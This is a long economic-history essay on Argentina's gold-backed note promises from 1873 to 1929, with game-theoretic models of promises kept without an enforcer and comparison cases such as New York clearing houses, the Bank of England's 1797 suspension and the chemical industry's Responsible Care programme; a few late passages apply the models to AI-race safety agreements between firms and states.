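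The case is an imperfect test of a single issuer, because the Banco Nacional opened in November 1873 and had issued 4.5 million pesos of its own notes by the following June. Williams says that the Province's bank was restricting its issue at that point and that the Banco Nacional took advantage, which is hard to reconcile with della Paolera and Taylor's account. Still, the other banks made up less than a tenth of the banking system. The Province's bank had nearly full control over the issue of notes, which nobody had in 1884, but it failed to keep the peg because its owner and its largest borrower both needed money.

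### The board that lasted

A currency board issues notes only against gold, at a fixed rate and without discretion. Argentina's was the Conversion Office, which Congress created in October 1890 during a financial crisis. *Relaunching the Gold Standard* (Della Paolera and Taylor, 2001) describes how the Office took the right to issue notes away from the banks. For the next nine years the country had a central issuer but no peg, because the Office had no gold.

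Foreign creditors tried to impose discipline in the meantime. The government agreed to withdraw 15 million pesos of notes a year for three years in return for a loan of 15 million pounds in January 1891. Instead, notes in circulation rose from 261 million pesos at the end of 1891 to 307 million at the end of 1893, partly because the government used new notes to set up a state bank, the Banco de la Nación. After that, the amount hardly changed. New taxes had brought the budget into surplus before interest payments, and a finance minister, Juan José Romero, had persuaded the creditors to accept about half the interest due until 1898. The gold premium fell from 257 per cent in 1894 to 125 per cent in 1899.

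The law that created the Office had promised an eventual return to the old par of one to one. By 1898 this prospect alarmed exporters. The gold premium fell from 176 per cent in August to 112 in December, so exporters who had paid their costs in cheap paper pesos now received fewer of them for their gold earnings. In October 1899 Congress abandoned the old par and fixed the rate at 2.27 paper pesos per gold peso, close to the market rate. This made the 291 million paper pesos in circulation a claim on about 128 million gold pesos, instead of 291 million at the old par.

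The government broke an older promise to pay gold when it made what became Argentina's most durable one, and opponents called this a partial bankruptcy. Williams thought the charge was irrefutable but not very important, because the notes had passed from hand to hand for years and no identifiable person had lost by the change.

The Office's rule allowed only one way to issue notes. According to Della Paolera and Taylor's *Calm Before a Storm* (2001), five directors approved by the Senate ran the Office for five-year terms and were personally liable for any illegal use of the gold. These were real safeguards, and the Province's bank had nothing like them in 1873.

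But the Office opened without any gold, and by della Paolera and Taylor's figures it held none until 1903. If many people had asked for gold before then, it could not have paid them. The Office was able to keep its promise because people brought gold in. From 1900 until Williams wrote, exports exceeded imports in every year but one, and net imports of specie between 1900 and 1915 came to about 290 million gold pesos. The world's gold stock was also growing more than twice as fast as in the 1870s and 1880s, and European investors were lending again. Williams believed that the paper peso would eventually have reached the old par without any law.

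This makes it difficult to say how much the board itself achieved. Its single issuer, strict rule, cheaper rate and independent directors coincided with good trade and sounder public finances, and this combination occurred only once. The exchange office had also worked well while gold was flowing in, so it is more useful to compare how the two performed when gold flowed out.

In 1913 credit tightened in London and gold began to leave Argentina. The Office did not replace the notes that people exchanged for gold, and the broader money supply shrank. In early August 1914 depositors ran on the banks. Bank leaders asked the government for a week's closure, and the government suspended gold payments. Congress then allowed the Office to issue emergency notes as long as gold covered at least 40 per cent of the total. Gold covered 72 per cent, so the Office could have issued many more notes, but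 it refused to issue any without gold backing. This refusal is the best evidence that the Office's rule constrained it, although refusing was easier once nobody could exchange notes for gold.

A cover of 72 per cent did not prevent suspension, but it may have limited the damage. The peso lost less than 2 per cent against gold in 1915, whereas the gold premium had averaged 37 per cent in the year after the suspension of 1884. Some of the difference arose because most of Europe had left gold too, the government prohibited gold exports, and Argentina had an exceptional trade surplus in 1915.

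### The same board fails in two years

Argentina returned to gold in 1927 and abandoned it in December 1929. The issuer, the rate and the rule for new notes were the same as before, but the banks had changed. Della Paolera and Taylor (2001), in *Bailing Out*, trace the failure to the emergency laws of 1914, which let the Banco de la Nación lend to private banks against their outstanding loans. It charged them 4.5 per cent, less than it paid its own customers on time deposits, and the private banks had a strong incentive to hand over their worst loans as security. The Banco de la Nación's reserves fell from 64 per cent of deposits in 1914 to 30 per cent in 1927 and 16 per cent in 1929, when the other banks held about 10 per cent.

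A currency board backs notes, but most people's money is in bank deposits. A worried depositor can withdraw notes from a bank and exchange them for gold at the board. After a shock, the same economy can settle down or fall into a run, depending on how large bank reserves were when the shock came. With large reserves, a few withdrawals frighten nobody and higher interest rates bring money back, but when reserves are thin, each withdrawal makes the remaining depositors more nervous and higher rates don't reassure them.

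Della Paolera and Taylor tested this on monthly figures and found that in 1908–1913 reserves and gold tended to return to normal after a disturbance. They had too few months to run the same test for 1927–1929, so their account of that failure relies more on reserves and gold falling together, with gold ending about 40 per cent below its trend. Their account is plausible, but it doesn't show that better-run banks would have survived the world depression with the peg intact.

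A central issuer in 1884 would have faced a version of this problem. Notes were less than half of the money supply, and depositors could also demand gold, so an office that controlled only the notes would not have controlled most of the claims on gold.

### What the government did once it had control

The years after 1884 offer a more direct test, because the decrees of January 1885 gave the national government the control over note issue that it had lacked during the crisis. The government also promised that gold payments would resume around the start of 1887.

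The government soon loosened its own limits. Congress doubled the Banco Nacional's allowance in October 1885, and in December 1886 the government allowed the Province's bank another seven million pesos. That same month Congress postponed the resumption of convertibility to January 1889. The new president, Miguel Juárez Celman, had argued that it should come from the growth of the country's wealth "and not by law." By 1889 nobody in government still claimed that it would happen.

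The sources are less clear on how much the banks used these permissions. Cachanosky's *The Law of National Guaranteed Banks in Argentina, 1887–1890* has a table in which the Banco Nacional's notes rise to 41.3 million by December 1886 and the total reaches 85.3 million. He reads these as notes issued. Williams gives the same total as the legal maximum, and puts the amount in circulation at 80.3 million in one passage and 89.2 million in another. The reserves in Cachanosky's table also look like legal requirements, because the table lists 9.9 million pesos for the Banco Nacional in early 1885, just after the bank had almost run out of gold.

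The following figures combine Williams's series for notes and the gold premium with della Paolera and Taylor's estimates of specie. Notes are in millions of paper pesos and specie in millions of gold pesos, both at year-end. The premium is the yearly average.

| Year | Notes in circulation | Gold premium | Specie in banks | Specie held by the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1885 | 74.8 | 37% | 17.4 | 3.4 |
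| 1886 | 89.2 | 39% | 26.5 | 6.6 |
| 1887 | 94.1 | 35% | 21.9 | 11.1 |
| 1888 | 129.5 | 48% | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| 1889 | 163.7 | 91% | 22.0 | 30.4 |
| 1890 | 245.1 | 151% | 10.0 | 44.3 |
| 1891 | 261.4 | 287% | 7.9 | 53.9 |

Williams thought that if Argentina was going to resume convertibility at all, 1887 was clearly the time. The gold premium was low and had fallen a little while the quantity of notes rose, and the foreign account was in surplus. He reports that the banks held 45 million pesos in specie at the end of 1886, far more than the 27.3 million the law required. That figure cannot be right if it refers to gold, since della Paolera and Taylor put all the specie in the country at 33 million. Williams himself says elsewhere that the two official banks had only 15.5 million at the start of 1887.

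On that smaller figure, the two banks' gold came to about 17 per cent of all notes. The ratio had been 11 per cent at the end of 1884, when they could no longer keep the peg. The surplus on the foreign account also came from new foreign borrowing, which Williams blamed for the breakdown of 1884. So resumption at the old par looks possible in 1887, but would probably have failed again when lending dried up at the end of the decade. Resuming at the market rate, as Argentina did in 1899, would have been safer. At 1.35 paper pesos per gold peso, the notes of 1886 would have been a claim on about 66 million gold pesos instead of 89 million. Even then, the banks would have needed to stop issuing more notes, which neither they nor the government wanted.

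### The law that closed the way back

In November 1887 Congress passed the Law of National Guaranteed Banks, modelled loosely on the banking system of the United States. Any bank with capital of 250,000 pesos could now issue notes if it bought special government bonds. The bank paid 85 gold pesos for a bond with a face value of 100, which earned 4.5 per cent interest, and received 100 pesos in notes that everyone had to accept as money. The gold would stay on deposit for two years, after which the government could use it to repay foreign debt.

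The banks had no duty to pay gold for their notes, though the law looked like a step towards convertibility because gold came in with each new note. The law had already assigned that gold to the government's creditors. The provinces, which owned most of the banks that joined, had little gold of their own and borrowed it abroad. Nine provincial loans in 1888 raised their foreign debt by 47 million gold pesos at face value.

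At first the banks more or less followed the rules. By December 1888 they had issued 39 million pesos in new notes, and the government had received 33 million gold pesos, as the bond price of 85 implies. Later the government accepted promises of payment instead of gold, and the Banco Nacional received its bonds free under a clause of the law. In the end the government handed over bonds worth 197 million pesos and received 76.5 million in gold. The provincial bank of Córdoba, Juárez Celman's home province, had about 33 million pesos of notes in circulation. Roughly half or more of these were unauthorised, depending on whether one uses Cachanosky's figures or Williams's.

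The government then spent the gold trying to hold down the premium. In 1889 it sold gold for paper pesos, which should have reduced the quantity of paper, but the notes were lent out again and the borrowers could use them to buy more gold. The banks had lost gold in 1884 in much the same way. By December 1889 the Banco Nacional's remaining gold was worth only six million paper pesos. Resuming convertibility would have required the government to accumulate gold and limit notes, but under the law of 1887 it gave up gold and let the quantity of notes grow.

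The final crisis came in 1890, when the government could no longer borrow abroad. Baring Brothers, a London bank with large holdings of Argentine securities, had to be rescued that November. The Banco Nacional and the Province's bank closed in April 1891.

### Central control or state interference

Della Paolera and Taylor see the lack of a national monetary authority as a basic defect of the 1883 system. On this view, the solution was to take the right to issue notes away from the banks, as the 1890 law did.

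Two other writers blame state interference. Ravier, writing on the years 1822–1881, blames monopolies that governments granted to particular banks. Cachanosky discusses the law of 1887, which historians have often called a free banking law. By free banking he means a system in which any bank may issue notes, people can redeem the notes in gold or another outside money, and banks are free to choose how much to hold in reserve and whom to lend to. But the law obliged banks to lend to the government by buying its bonds, and their notes were not redeemable. It also limited the notes of all banks together to 40 million pesos, which gave each bank a reason to issue quickly before the others used up the allowance.

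Cachanosky is right that the system of 1887 was not free banking, but this doesn't show that free banks would have kept the peg in 1884. The evidence from banks' cash holdings is suggestive at best. He reports that in 1889 the Province's bank held cash worth 5.8 per cent of its deposits while private banks held 34 per cent, partly because the official banks were financing their governments. But by the late 1920s private banks had thin reserves too. A critic of state interference could say that they had learned to rely on the Banco de la Nación, and a supporter of central control could say that nobody was supervising them.

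Each side explains part of what happened in 1884. The banks lacked a common reserve rule, and no outside body could make them shrink their lending when gold left. But a national authority would then have answered to a government that owned a large share of the Banco Nacional, owed money to the Province's bank and was borrowing abroad for railways. The same government gained control of the note limits in 1885 and relaxed them within nine months. Central control alone would probably have changed little. The arrangement needed someone who could refuse credit to governments and to the banks they owned, which the single issuer of 1873 could not do either.

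Although they disagree about free banking, neither della Paolera and Taylor nor Cachanosky argues that banks would keep a promise to pay gold without enforcement. Cachanosky's free banks would operate under courts that enforce their contracts, so a bank that refused gold to a noteholder could face a lawsuit and perhaps ruin, even without a central bank. The decrees of January 1885 removed that threat by excusing the banks from paying. For AI developers, this may suggest that the existence of an enforcer matters less than whether the developers can overrule it or get themselves excused, though neither side draws that inference.

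Roca was president both in 1885, when he excused the banks, and in 1899, when he supported the law that placed the gold under directors whom the Senate had to approve. Argentina also had a large trade surplus the second time. Even so, when war with Chile threatened in 1902, his government took about 12 million gold pesos from a separate fund for redeeming the old notes. It put back 10 million the following year.

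## When can a promise without an enforcer survive a shock?

People often keep promises that nobody can force them to keep, because they expect to deal with each other again. A party that breaks its promise may lose more later than it gains, when the others stop trusting it or stop keeping their own promises. Economists have worked out when that threat is enough to keep a promise in place, mostly by studying cartels, which are groups of firms that agree to keep prices high and can't sue each other for cheating. A separate literature covers runs on pegged currencies.

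### The gain now and the loss later

In a hypothetical example with invented payoffs, two banks issue notes that circulate side by side. If both pay gold on demand, the public trusts paper money and each bank earns 3 per period. If only one stops paying, it keeps its gold, still benefits from the public's trust and earns 5. If both stop, each earns 1. Each bank pays gold as long as the other does, and stops for good once the other has stopped. A bank that breaks the promise therefore gains 2 once (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 in every later period (1 instead of 3).

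How much the later losses matter depends on *d*, the weight a bank puts on the next period compared with the present one. A loss of 1 in every future period counts today as *d* + *d*² + *d*³ and so on, which adds up to *d*/(1−*d*). Keeping the promise pays if

one-time gain ≤ *d*/(1−*d*) × loss per period.

With a gain of 2 and a loss of 2, *d* must be at least 0.5 for the promise to hold. If a crisis makes gold so valuable that being the only bank to break the promise brings in 9 instead of 5 for one period, the gain rises to 6. The later loss is still 2, so *d* must now be at least 0.75. A bank with a *d* of 0.6 would keep its promise for years and break it in the first such crisis, even though it was as honest and patient as before.

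The weight *d* also depends on whether the bank expects to survive. At an interest rate of 8 per cent a year, a bank that is sure to survive has a *d* of about 0.93. If it has a one-in-five chance of closing each year, its *d* is about 0.74, just too low to sustain the promise in the crisis. A shock can therefore weaken the promise in two ways, by raising the gain from a breach and by making the bank's survival less certain.

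Rotemberg and Saloner (1986), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, studied what happens when the temptation to cheat is temporarily high. In their model, demand varies at random, and a firm that slightly undercuts its cartel takes the whole market. A boom increases the gain from cheating but not the punishment, which is the loss of future profits that depend on average demand. A temporary boom is therefore more dangerous to the cartel than a lasting one. In the two-bank example, doubling all payoffs permanently leaves the required *d* at 0.5, but doubling them for a single period raises it to 0.67.

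The number of parties also matters. If demand is constant, a firm in a cartel of *N* equal members can multiply its profit by *N* for one period by undercutting the others, so *d* must be at least 1 − 1/*N*, which is 0.5 for two firms and 0.8 for five.

The cartel in the model survives a boom by lowering its price just enough to make undercutting unattractive and raising it again afterwards. But Rotemberg and Saloner also consider firms that can choose only between the full monopoly price and open competition. These firms stop cooperating whenever demand is high enough. A currency peg is closer to the second case, since a bank that pays 90 centavos in gold for a one-peso note has broken its promise. As evidence, Rotemberg and Saloner cite price wars among railroads in the 1880s and carmakers in the 1950s, which happened when demand was high, and cement prices, which tended to move against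 the business cycle. They concede that one can also build models in which recessions cause price wars.

A high *d* makes it possible for the promise to hold but doesn't guarantee it. If each bank expects the other to stop paying, its best reply is to stop too, so it is always possible that neither pays. The promise also depends on banks actually suffering a loss after a breach. If the government declares the notes forced currency, people must go on accepting them, and the loss might shrink from 2 per period to 0.5. The promise could then survive the crisis only if *d* were at least 0.92. The decrees of early 1885 presumably had a similar effect, and banks that expected such help had less reason to keep paying.

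### When a breach is hard to see

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language (2026)* proves that two sufficiently patient parties who meet repeatedly can keep an agreement indefinitely. The proof relies on the strong condition that, after every round, both parties learn for certain whether either of them broke the agreement.

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models firms that agree to limit production but can't observe each other's output. They see only the market price, which falls if a firm overproduces or if customers buy less. So they agree on a trigger price. When the market price drops below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed time and then resume cooperating.

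In equilibrium no firm cheats, and every firm knows this. Price wars still break out occasionally because demand is sometimes weak. The firms must carry them out, since a firm that expected the others to excuse every low price would overproduce. The punishment hits every firm because they cannot single out a suspect.

In the two-bank example, if a bank has only a 50 per cent chance of ever discovering the other's breach, the required *d* rises from 0.5 to 0.67 in normal times and from 0.75 to 0.86 in the crisis. If there is also a 10 per cent chance in each period that the banks mistakenly think they see a breach and stop cooperating for good, the thresholds rise to 0.77 and 0.97. False alarms raise the thresholds so much because a bank that keeps its promise may be punished anyway, and because the cooperation it is protecting will probably not last. The firms in Green and Porter's model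 do better because their punishments end.

A customer who asks for gold and doesn't get it knows at once that the bank has broken its promise. The bank's conduct before the refusal is much harder to judge, because a shrinking reserve looks the same from outside whether the directors have lent recklessly or importers have had unusually large bills to pay. Historians still can't confirm whether the Bank of the Province of Buenos Aires stopped paying out gold in June 1884. These difficulties make the Bureau of Inspection of Banks look a little more useful than its lack of penalties suggests. If inspectors had published reliable figures for gold and notes, they could have helped the public tell a careless bank from an unlucky one, though this would have mattered only if people had somewhere better to take their business.

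### The load on a bank that keeps paying

In the two-bank example, one bank's breach hurts the other by damaging trust in paper money. With gold, a breach also has a more mechanical effect, because people who can't get gold from one bank will try another.

At the end of 1884 the Banco Nacional had issued 28 million of the country's 61.7 million pesos in notes, or 45 per cent. If demand for gold is spread across the banks in proportion to their notes, the Banco Nacional pays about 45 of every 100 pesos demanded while all the banks are paying. If the others stop, it pays the full 100, about 2.2 times as much, although it has not issued any more notes.

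If the banks had paid the whole 1884 deficit of 13.9 million pesos in gold at an even pace, the Banco Nacional's share would have been 6.3 million. The 6.5 million in specie it held at the start of the year would just have covered that. If the other banks had all stopped paying gold at midyear, the Banco Nacional would have had to pay 10.1 million over the year.

This is only an illustration. It assumes that total demand for gold stayed the same when banks dropped out, that people could swap the other banks' notes for Banco Nacional notes at par, and that each bank's share of the notes was the same all year. If only the Province's bank had dropped out, the load would have risen by a factor of 1.8 to 2.2, depending on how many notes the smaller banks had issued. The Banco Nacional could also have refused the other banks' notes, which would have limited the claims on it to its own 28 million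 pesos in notes. In reality, foreign credits and sales of securities covered much of the deficit.

When one bank stops paying out gold, the others must meet its share of the demand, and a smaller bank faces a steeper increase. If five equal banks share the demand, the first departure raises the load on each of the others by a quarter, and the last bank left carries five times its original load. A bank that could manage one and a half times its normal load would survive the first departure but not the second. In the repeated game, patience protects the promise, but here each departure pushes the remaining banks closer to running out of gold, even if all of them are patient and can see exactly what the others are doing.

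This effect arises where total demand is fixed, so that whatever one party turns away moves to the others. Some shared promises lack it. If a cartel member cheats, the others lose sales, but no one asks them to meet the cheater's obligations.

### How a run starts

People who hold notes also have to guess what other people will do. Krugman's *A Model of Balance-of-Payments Crises* (1979) describes a typical currency crisis. A government's reserves decline gradually while it defends a peg, then speculators suddenly buy up what is left, usually well before the reserves would have run out at that pace.

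*The Logic of Currency Crises* (Obstfeld, 1994) restates the model and explains the timing. The authorities keep expanding credit whatever happens to their reserves. While the peg lasts, people want to hold a fixed amount of money, so they exchange the surplus for foreign currency or gold. Say they hold 100 pesos, backed by 60 pesos of loans and 40 of gold, and loans grow by 10 a year. The gold would then last four years. But once the peg is gone, people expect the peso to keep losing value and want to hold less of it, say 85 pesos at the old rate.

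The attack comes when loans reach 85, after two and a half years. Speculators then take the last 15 pesos of gold, and the remaining paper is exactly what people want to hold. If they attacked earlier, paper would be scarce, the peso would rise and they would lose money. If they all waited longer, the peso would fall as soon as the gold was gone, so each of them would want to buy gold just before the others. In this model the growth of credit causes the run, even though it looks like a panic, so calming the speculators would not save the peg.

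della Paolera and Taylor interpret the end of Argentina's earlier peg in 1876 in this way, with loose fiscal policy draining the reserves and a final attack in Krugman's style. Much of 1884 fits too, since the official banks went on lending while they lost gold.

*Rational and Self-Fulfilling Balance-of-Payments Crises* (Obstfeld 1984) showed that a run can also destroy a peg that would otherwise have lasted. The example again has 100 pesos of money, but loans now stay at 90 indefinitely, and gold worth 10 pesos backs the rest. If speculators take all the gold and nothing else changes, 90 pesos are left for people who want 100. The peso rises and the speculators lose, so nobody attacks. But if people believe that the government would respond to a run by printing money, they will want only 85 pesos after the peg ends. With 90 in circulation, the peso falls, so everyone who expects a run has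 a reason to join it. This belief makes a run possible even though the government would never have printed the money without one.

Large reserves prevent such an attack. If loans were only 60, too little paper would remain after an attack even for people who expected inflation, so the attack wouldn't be profitable. Obstfeld compares the problem to a bank run, except that a run on a currency succeeds only if people expect the authorities to give in. He mentions Argentina and Chile in the early 1980s as places where capital flight may have signalled more inflation to come.

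Anyone who expected looser money after the suspension of 1884 was right, but this doesn't show that people acted on that expectation in December. For the Banco Nacional, whose gold was almost gone, Krugman's explanation seems sufficient. Expectations may have mattered more for the Province's bank, which might have continued for a while if fewer people had wanted gold.

In the later paper, Obstfeld treats the end of a peg as a choice. Governments can borrow reserves, raise interest rates or cut spending, and they abandon the peg when defending it does more harm than good. If investors expect a devaluation, they demand higher interest rates, which makes the peg harder to defend and devaluation more likely. Sweden raised its overnight lending rate to 500 per cent in September 1992 to defend its peg to other European currencies, and the peg survived. In November it let the currency float without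 a similar fight. The September defence had been painful. Britain and Italy had also left the European exchange rate system by then, so holding on did less to prove that Sweden belonged among countries with stable currencies. When others break a promise, the remaining parties may find it harder to keep and may gain less by keeping it.

### A promise with a way out

A promise might survive a shock better with an escape clause, a term that lets a party suspend its promise under stated conditions and requires it to return afterwards. In the two-bank example, suppose the crisis comes in one period out of ten and the clause excuses both banks from paying gold in that period. Each earns 1 during the crisis, so the promise is worth an average of 2.8 per period instead of 3. But the banks now have to resist only the ordinary temptation, so the required *d* drops from 0.75 to 0.53 and the promise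 is much easier to keep outside the crisis.

Bordo and Kydland (1992) argue in *The Gold Standard as a Rule* that the gold standard of the leading countries let a government stop paying gold during a major war, on the understanding that it would return to the old rate once the war and a period of adjustment were over. The understanding mattered because a government that has borrowed in paper money is tempted to let the money lose value and repay its lenders with less. Lenders who foresee this will charge more or refuse to lend. If they believe the government will return to the old rate, it can borrow on reasonable terms when it most needs to.

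Britain is Bordo and Kydland's main example. The Bank of England stopped paying gold in February 1797, after a run and the threat of a French invasion. People expected the suspension to last a few months, but it lasted twenty-four years. After the war ended in 1815, the Bank asked for more time whenever a date for resumption approached. Parliament fixed a timetable in 1819, and the Bank resumed paying gold at the old price in 1821. Bordo and Kydland count the delays after 1815 as departures from the rule but give more weight to the eventual return.

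Nobody had announced the conditions or the length of the suspension in 1797, so one could object that this was hardly a rule. Bordo and Kydland admit that it is hard to tell a permitted suspension from the abandonment of a standard. But for most of the period few people in Parliament or the press proposed staying off gold or returning at a lower rate, which supports their reading that the suspension was a permitted one. The conditions may not need to be written down if everyone already shares an understanding of them, but a new promise doesn't have a century of habit behind it.

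Britain later used a narrower exception. An 1844 law limited how many notes the Bank of England could issue without gold backing. In the panics of 1847, 1857 and 1866, the government let the Bank exceed this limit. The Bank kept paying gold throughout and withdrew any extra notes soon afterwards. The limit was a means of keeping the promise to pay gold, and relaxing it protected that promise, partly because people trusted the Bank to reverse the change.

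An escape clause is credible only if outsiders can check whether its conditions have been met. Bordo and Schwartz (1994), in *The Specie Standard as a Contingent Rule*, say that it should be simple and cover only a few cases. A war is easy to verify, but a financial crisis is more suspicious because the authorities may have caused it. Bordo and Schwartz contrast such a clause with the one in the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates after the Second World War, which let countries change their rates in a "fundamental disequilibrium". Nobody ever defined the term, and speculators attacked currencies whenever a change seemed likely.

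Argentina's suspension doesn't meet these standards. Bordo and Schwartz link it to a financial crisis in Europe and expansionary fiscal policy at home, so outsiders would have struggled to separate bad luck from bad management. Under their definition, the postponed resumption and the lower value of the paper peso in 1899 both count as breaches. They note that war and deflation repeatedly kept Argentina, Brazil and Chile from staying on gold, but also that these countries couldn't control the prices of the exports they depended on. Australia and Canada had also borrowed heavily abroad, yet both kept their gold promises until the First World War.

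An escape clause also needs something to make the party that uses it return to its promise. Before 1914, Sweden's constitution allowed changes to the gold standard laws only if parliament passed them twice, with an election in between. Elsewhere, the main pressure to return was concern for reputation, above all the wish to borrow again.

### When there may be no next round

A promise without an enforcer must meet demanding conditions to survive a shock. A breach must lead to a real loss, and the others must notice it soon enough to respond. Those who keep the promise must be able to carry the extra load or share it. People must believe that a run will not bring looser policy. Any permitted suspension must depend on a condition that outsiders can verify, and it must end as promised. Most of these conditions depend on the parties still valuing the future after a breach. A bank that expects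 to fail next month has little reason to protect its reputation, and the same is true of a party that expects to be so far ahead that nobody can punish it.

The second case can reverse the usual argument. The two banks again have payoffs of 3, 5 and 1, but a breach now gives the breaker some chance of winning outright. A winner earns 10 in every later period and faces no punishment, while a breaker that fails to win earns 1 as before. For the promise to hold, *d* must be at least 0.65 if the chance of winning is 10 per cent, and at least 0.91 if it is 20 per cent. Above about 22 per cent, no value of *d* is high enough, because the expected future after a breach is better than the future with the promise, so a more patient party has a stronger reason to break it.

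No Argentine bank could have taken over the country's money for good by refusing to pay gold. By contrast, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (2025)* considers an agreement between two rival states or blocs in a race that one of them will eventually win. Such an agreement is more stable the less a side improves its chance of winning by defecting first, and the more the agreement reduces the risk of catastrophe, because a defector gives up that protection.

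How large the risk has to be depends on the payoffs. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment (2026)* uses a game in which unsafe play pays more than safe play in every round, whatever the rival does. If both players always play safe, each earns 59 on average. If both always play unsafe, each earns 68 on average, before accounting for the chance that an unsafe player loses everything. If that chance is below about 13 per cent, both do better by racing and have no reason to agree on safety. Above that level, both would gain from an agreement, but each would still be tempted to break it in every round.

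A shared danger can also make patience helpful again. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe (2026)*, profit-seeking AI firms choose between racing and pausing while safety research advances at a fixed speed. The leader may get a certain distance ahead of safety research and then pause until either the research or its rival catches up. Firms that care more about the future are more willing to pause, presumably because a disaster would destroy the leader's future profits too. Faster safety research and a higher risk of disaster also favour pausing. But in this pattern, only a firm that is ahead or level ever pauses.

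## How have other promises without a state enforcer fared?

These conditions come mostly from models, and Argentina's five banks are only one test of them. One failure cannot show how often such promises fail. Five other cases give a wider range of results, though a public authority was more closely involved in most of them than the usual accounts suggest.

| Who promised what | Who watched | Cost of a breach | Shock | What followed |
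|---|---|---|---|---|
| American clearing-house banks: to settle with each other and obey common rules | The other members | Discipline, then expulsion | Repeated panics up to 1907 | Members went on settling, but in the worst panics they limited cash to depositors |
| Bank of England: to pay gold for its notes | Parliament and the public | Damage to the nation's credit | Run and invasion scare, 1797 | Suspension, then payment at the old price from 1821 |
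| American chemical companies: to keep reducing pollution | Each company assessed itself | Expulsion, which the association never used | None in particular | Members improved no faster than other companies |
| American nuclear utilities: to meet common safety standards | Inspectors from the industry, and a federal regulator | Bad grades, dearer insurance, possible shutdown | Safety failures at one plant in the 1980s | The regulator closed the plant and executives lost their jobs |
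| Molecular biologists: to put off certain experiments | Nobody in particular | Loss of standing among colleagues | None | No known breach in seven months |

### Banks that shared their losses

A clearing house began as a room where clerks from a city's banks met every day to exchange cheques and settle the differences. New York's, founded in 1853, was the first in the United States. Members no longer had to collect cash from every other bank separately, and the clearing houses could demand a lot from them in return. McSherry and Wilson (2013) list audits, reserve requirements, ceilings on the interest paid to depositors and disciplinary action against members that broke the rules. The final penalty was expulsion, which removed a bank from the daily exchange and showed depositors that other bankers no longer trusted it.

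From 1860 the clearing houses also helped members during panics by issuing loan certificates. Suppose a bank owes the other members $100,000 at the end of the day while its depositors are queuing for cash. It gives the clearing house bonds and loans worth about $135,000 and receives $100,000 in certificates, which the other banks accept in place of cash. The bank pays interest until it redeems the certificates. If it fails and the collateral falls short, all the members share the loss. According to *Clearing House Currency*, the certificates were issued in denominations of $5,000 and $10,000 and at first had no use outside the clearing house, but they let clearing houses take on liabilities larger than their reserves. Gorton's *Clearinghouses and the Origin of Central Banking in the United States* (1985) argues that a panic turned the members into something like a single firm that insured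 deposits.

Argentina's banks had no arrangement in 1884 like that of the New York clearing house. When the Metropolitan National Bank closed in May of that year, the clearing house examined it and issued certificates against its assets, which allowed the bank to reopen the next day.

The certificates were not always enough, and in the panics of 1873, 1893 and 1907 New York's banks also limited cash payments to depositors. McSherry and Wilson list suspending payments among the tools clearing houses used in a crisis. The members therefore kept their promises to each other partly by jointly breaking their promise to depositors. Tallman and Moen, in *Liquidity Creation Without a Lender of Last Resort*, treat the certificates of 1907 as a substitute for a central bank, which the country did not have until Congress created one in 1913.

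The federal government also regulated many clearing-house members. As national banks, they had to hold a legal minimum of reserves and admit federal examiners. It is hard to tell how much membership helped, because clearing houses preferred banks that were already sound. *Clearinghouse loan certificates as interbank loans in the United States, 1860–1913* cites three sets of researchers who have studied whether members came through crises better than other banks.

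A clearing house in Buenos Aires would probably have helped only briefly, by pooling the two official banks' remaining gold and keeping the Banco Nacional open a little longer. Its certificates could replace only the cash that banks paid each other, and an importer with a bill due in Liverpool needed gold or pounds.

### Britain's return to gold

Britain's suspension of 1797 is the best-known case of a broken gold promise that the issuer later honoured in full. Argentina's government only approved what the banks had done, but Britain's government ordered the Bank of England to stop paying gold for its notes, and Parliament passed an act to cover the suspension within about ten weeks. The government was also the Bank's most important borrower, so it had good reason to relax a promise it could have enforced.

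Parliament kept watching the Bank. In 1810 a House of Commons committee blamed the Bank for issuing too many notes, which had reduced their value, and recommended a return to gold within two years, even if the war continued. The House rejected this in 1811, and Parliament did not set a timetable for the return until 1819.

The case is good evidence that a long suspension need not be permanent, but poor evidence about promises without an enforcer, because the Bank did not choose the date of its return. Parliament held itself to the old price even though a lower one would have been easier. Bordo and Kydland stress the wish to borrow again, but politics may also have helped, since many holders of government debt had influence in Parliament and stood to gain from being repaid in good money. In Argentina, by contrast, exporters gained from cheap paper money and opposed a return to the old price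 in the 1890s.

### Chemical companies that assessed themselves

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990, and industry polls found that most people did not distinguish one company from another. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main US trade body, adopted a programme called Responsible Care in October 1989 and required every member to join.

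The programme had six codes with more than 100 management practices, but it set no targets for results. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, and a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox studied the programme for *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000).

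King and Lenox used a federal register in which factories had to report their releases of toxic chemicals. Their data cover 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the facilities. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its danger, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each facility's emissions from its number of employees and its branch of the industry. A facility that emitted more than predicted scored as dirty for its size, and they tracked the scores from year to year.

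Firms that were dirtier than others in their branch were more likely to be members, as were large and well-known firms. Members' scores also improved more slowly than non-members' scores, though this result is less certain than the first. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, but that test relied on the few firms that joined or left during the period. They cautiously conclude that the programme did not speed up its members' improvement.

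The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. It improved faster after 1990 than before, but members of Responsible Care did not, so the acceleration came from companies outside the programme. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critical attention to non-members. They also admit that members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

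In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger re-examined the question using 2,735 plants and data up to 2001. They had two main criticisms of the earlier study. It relied on a measure of output that plants reported inconsistently (a plant whose output fell by 20 per cent might report 0.8, 8 or 80), and it did not properly account for companies choosing whether to join. A company that finds pollution hard to cut may join for advice, which would make the programme look less effective than it is.

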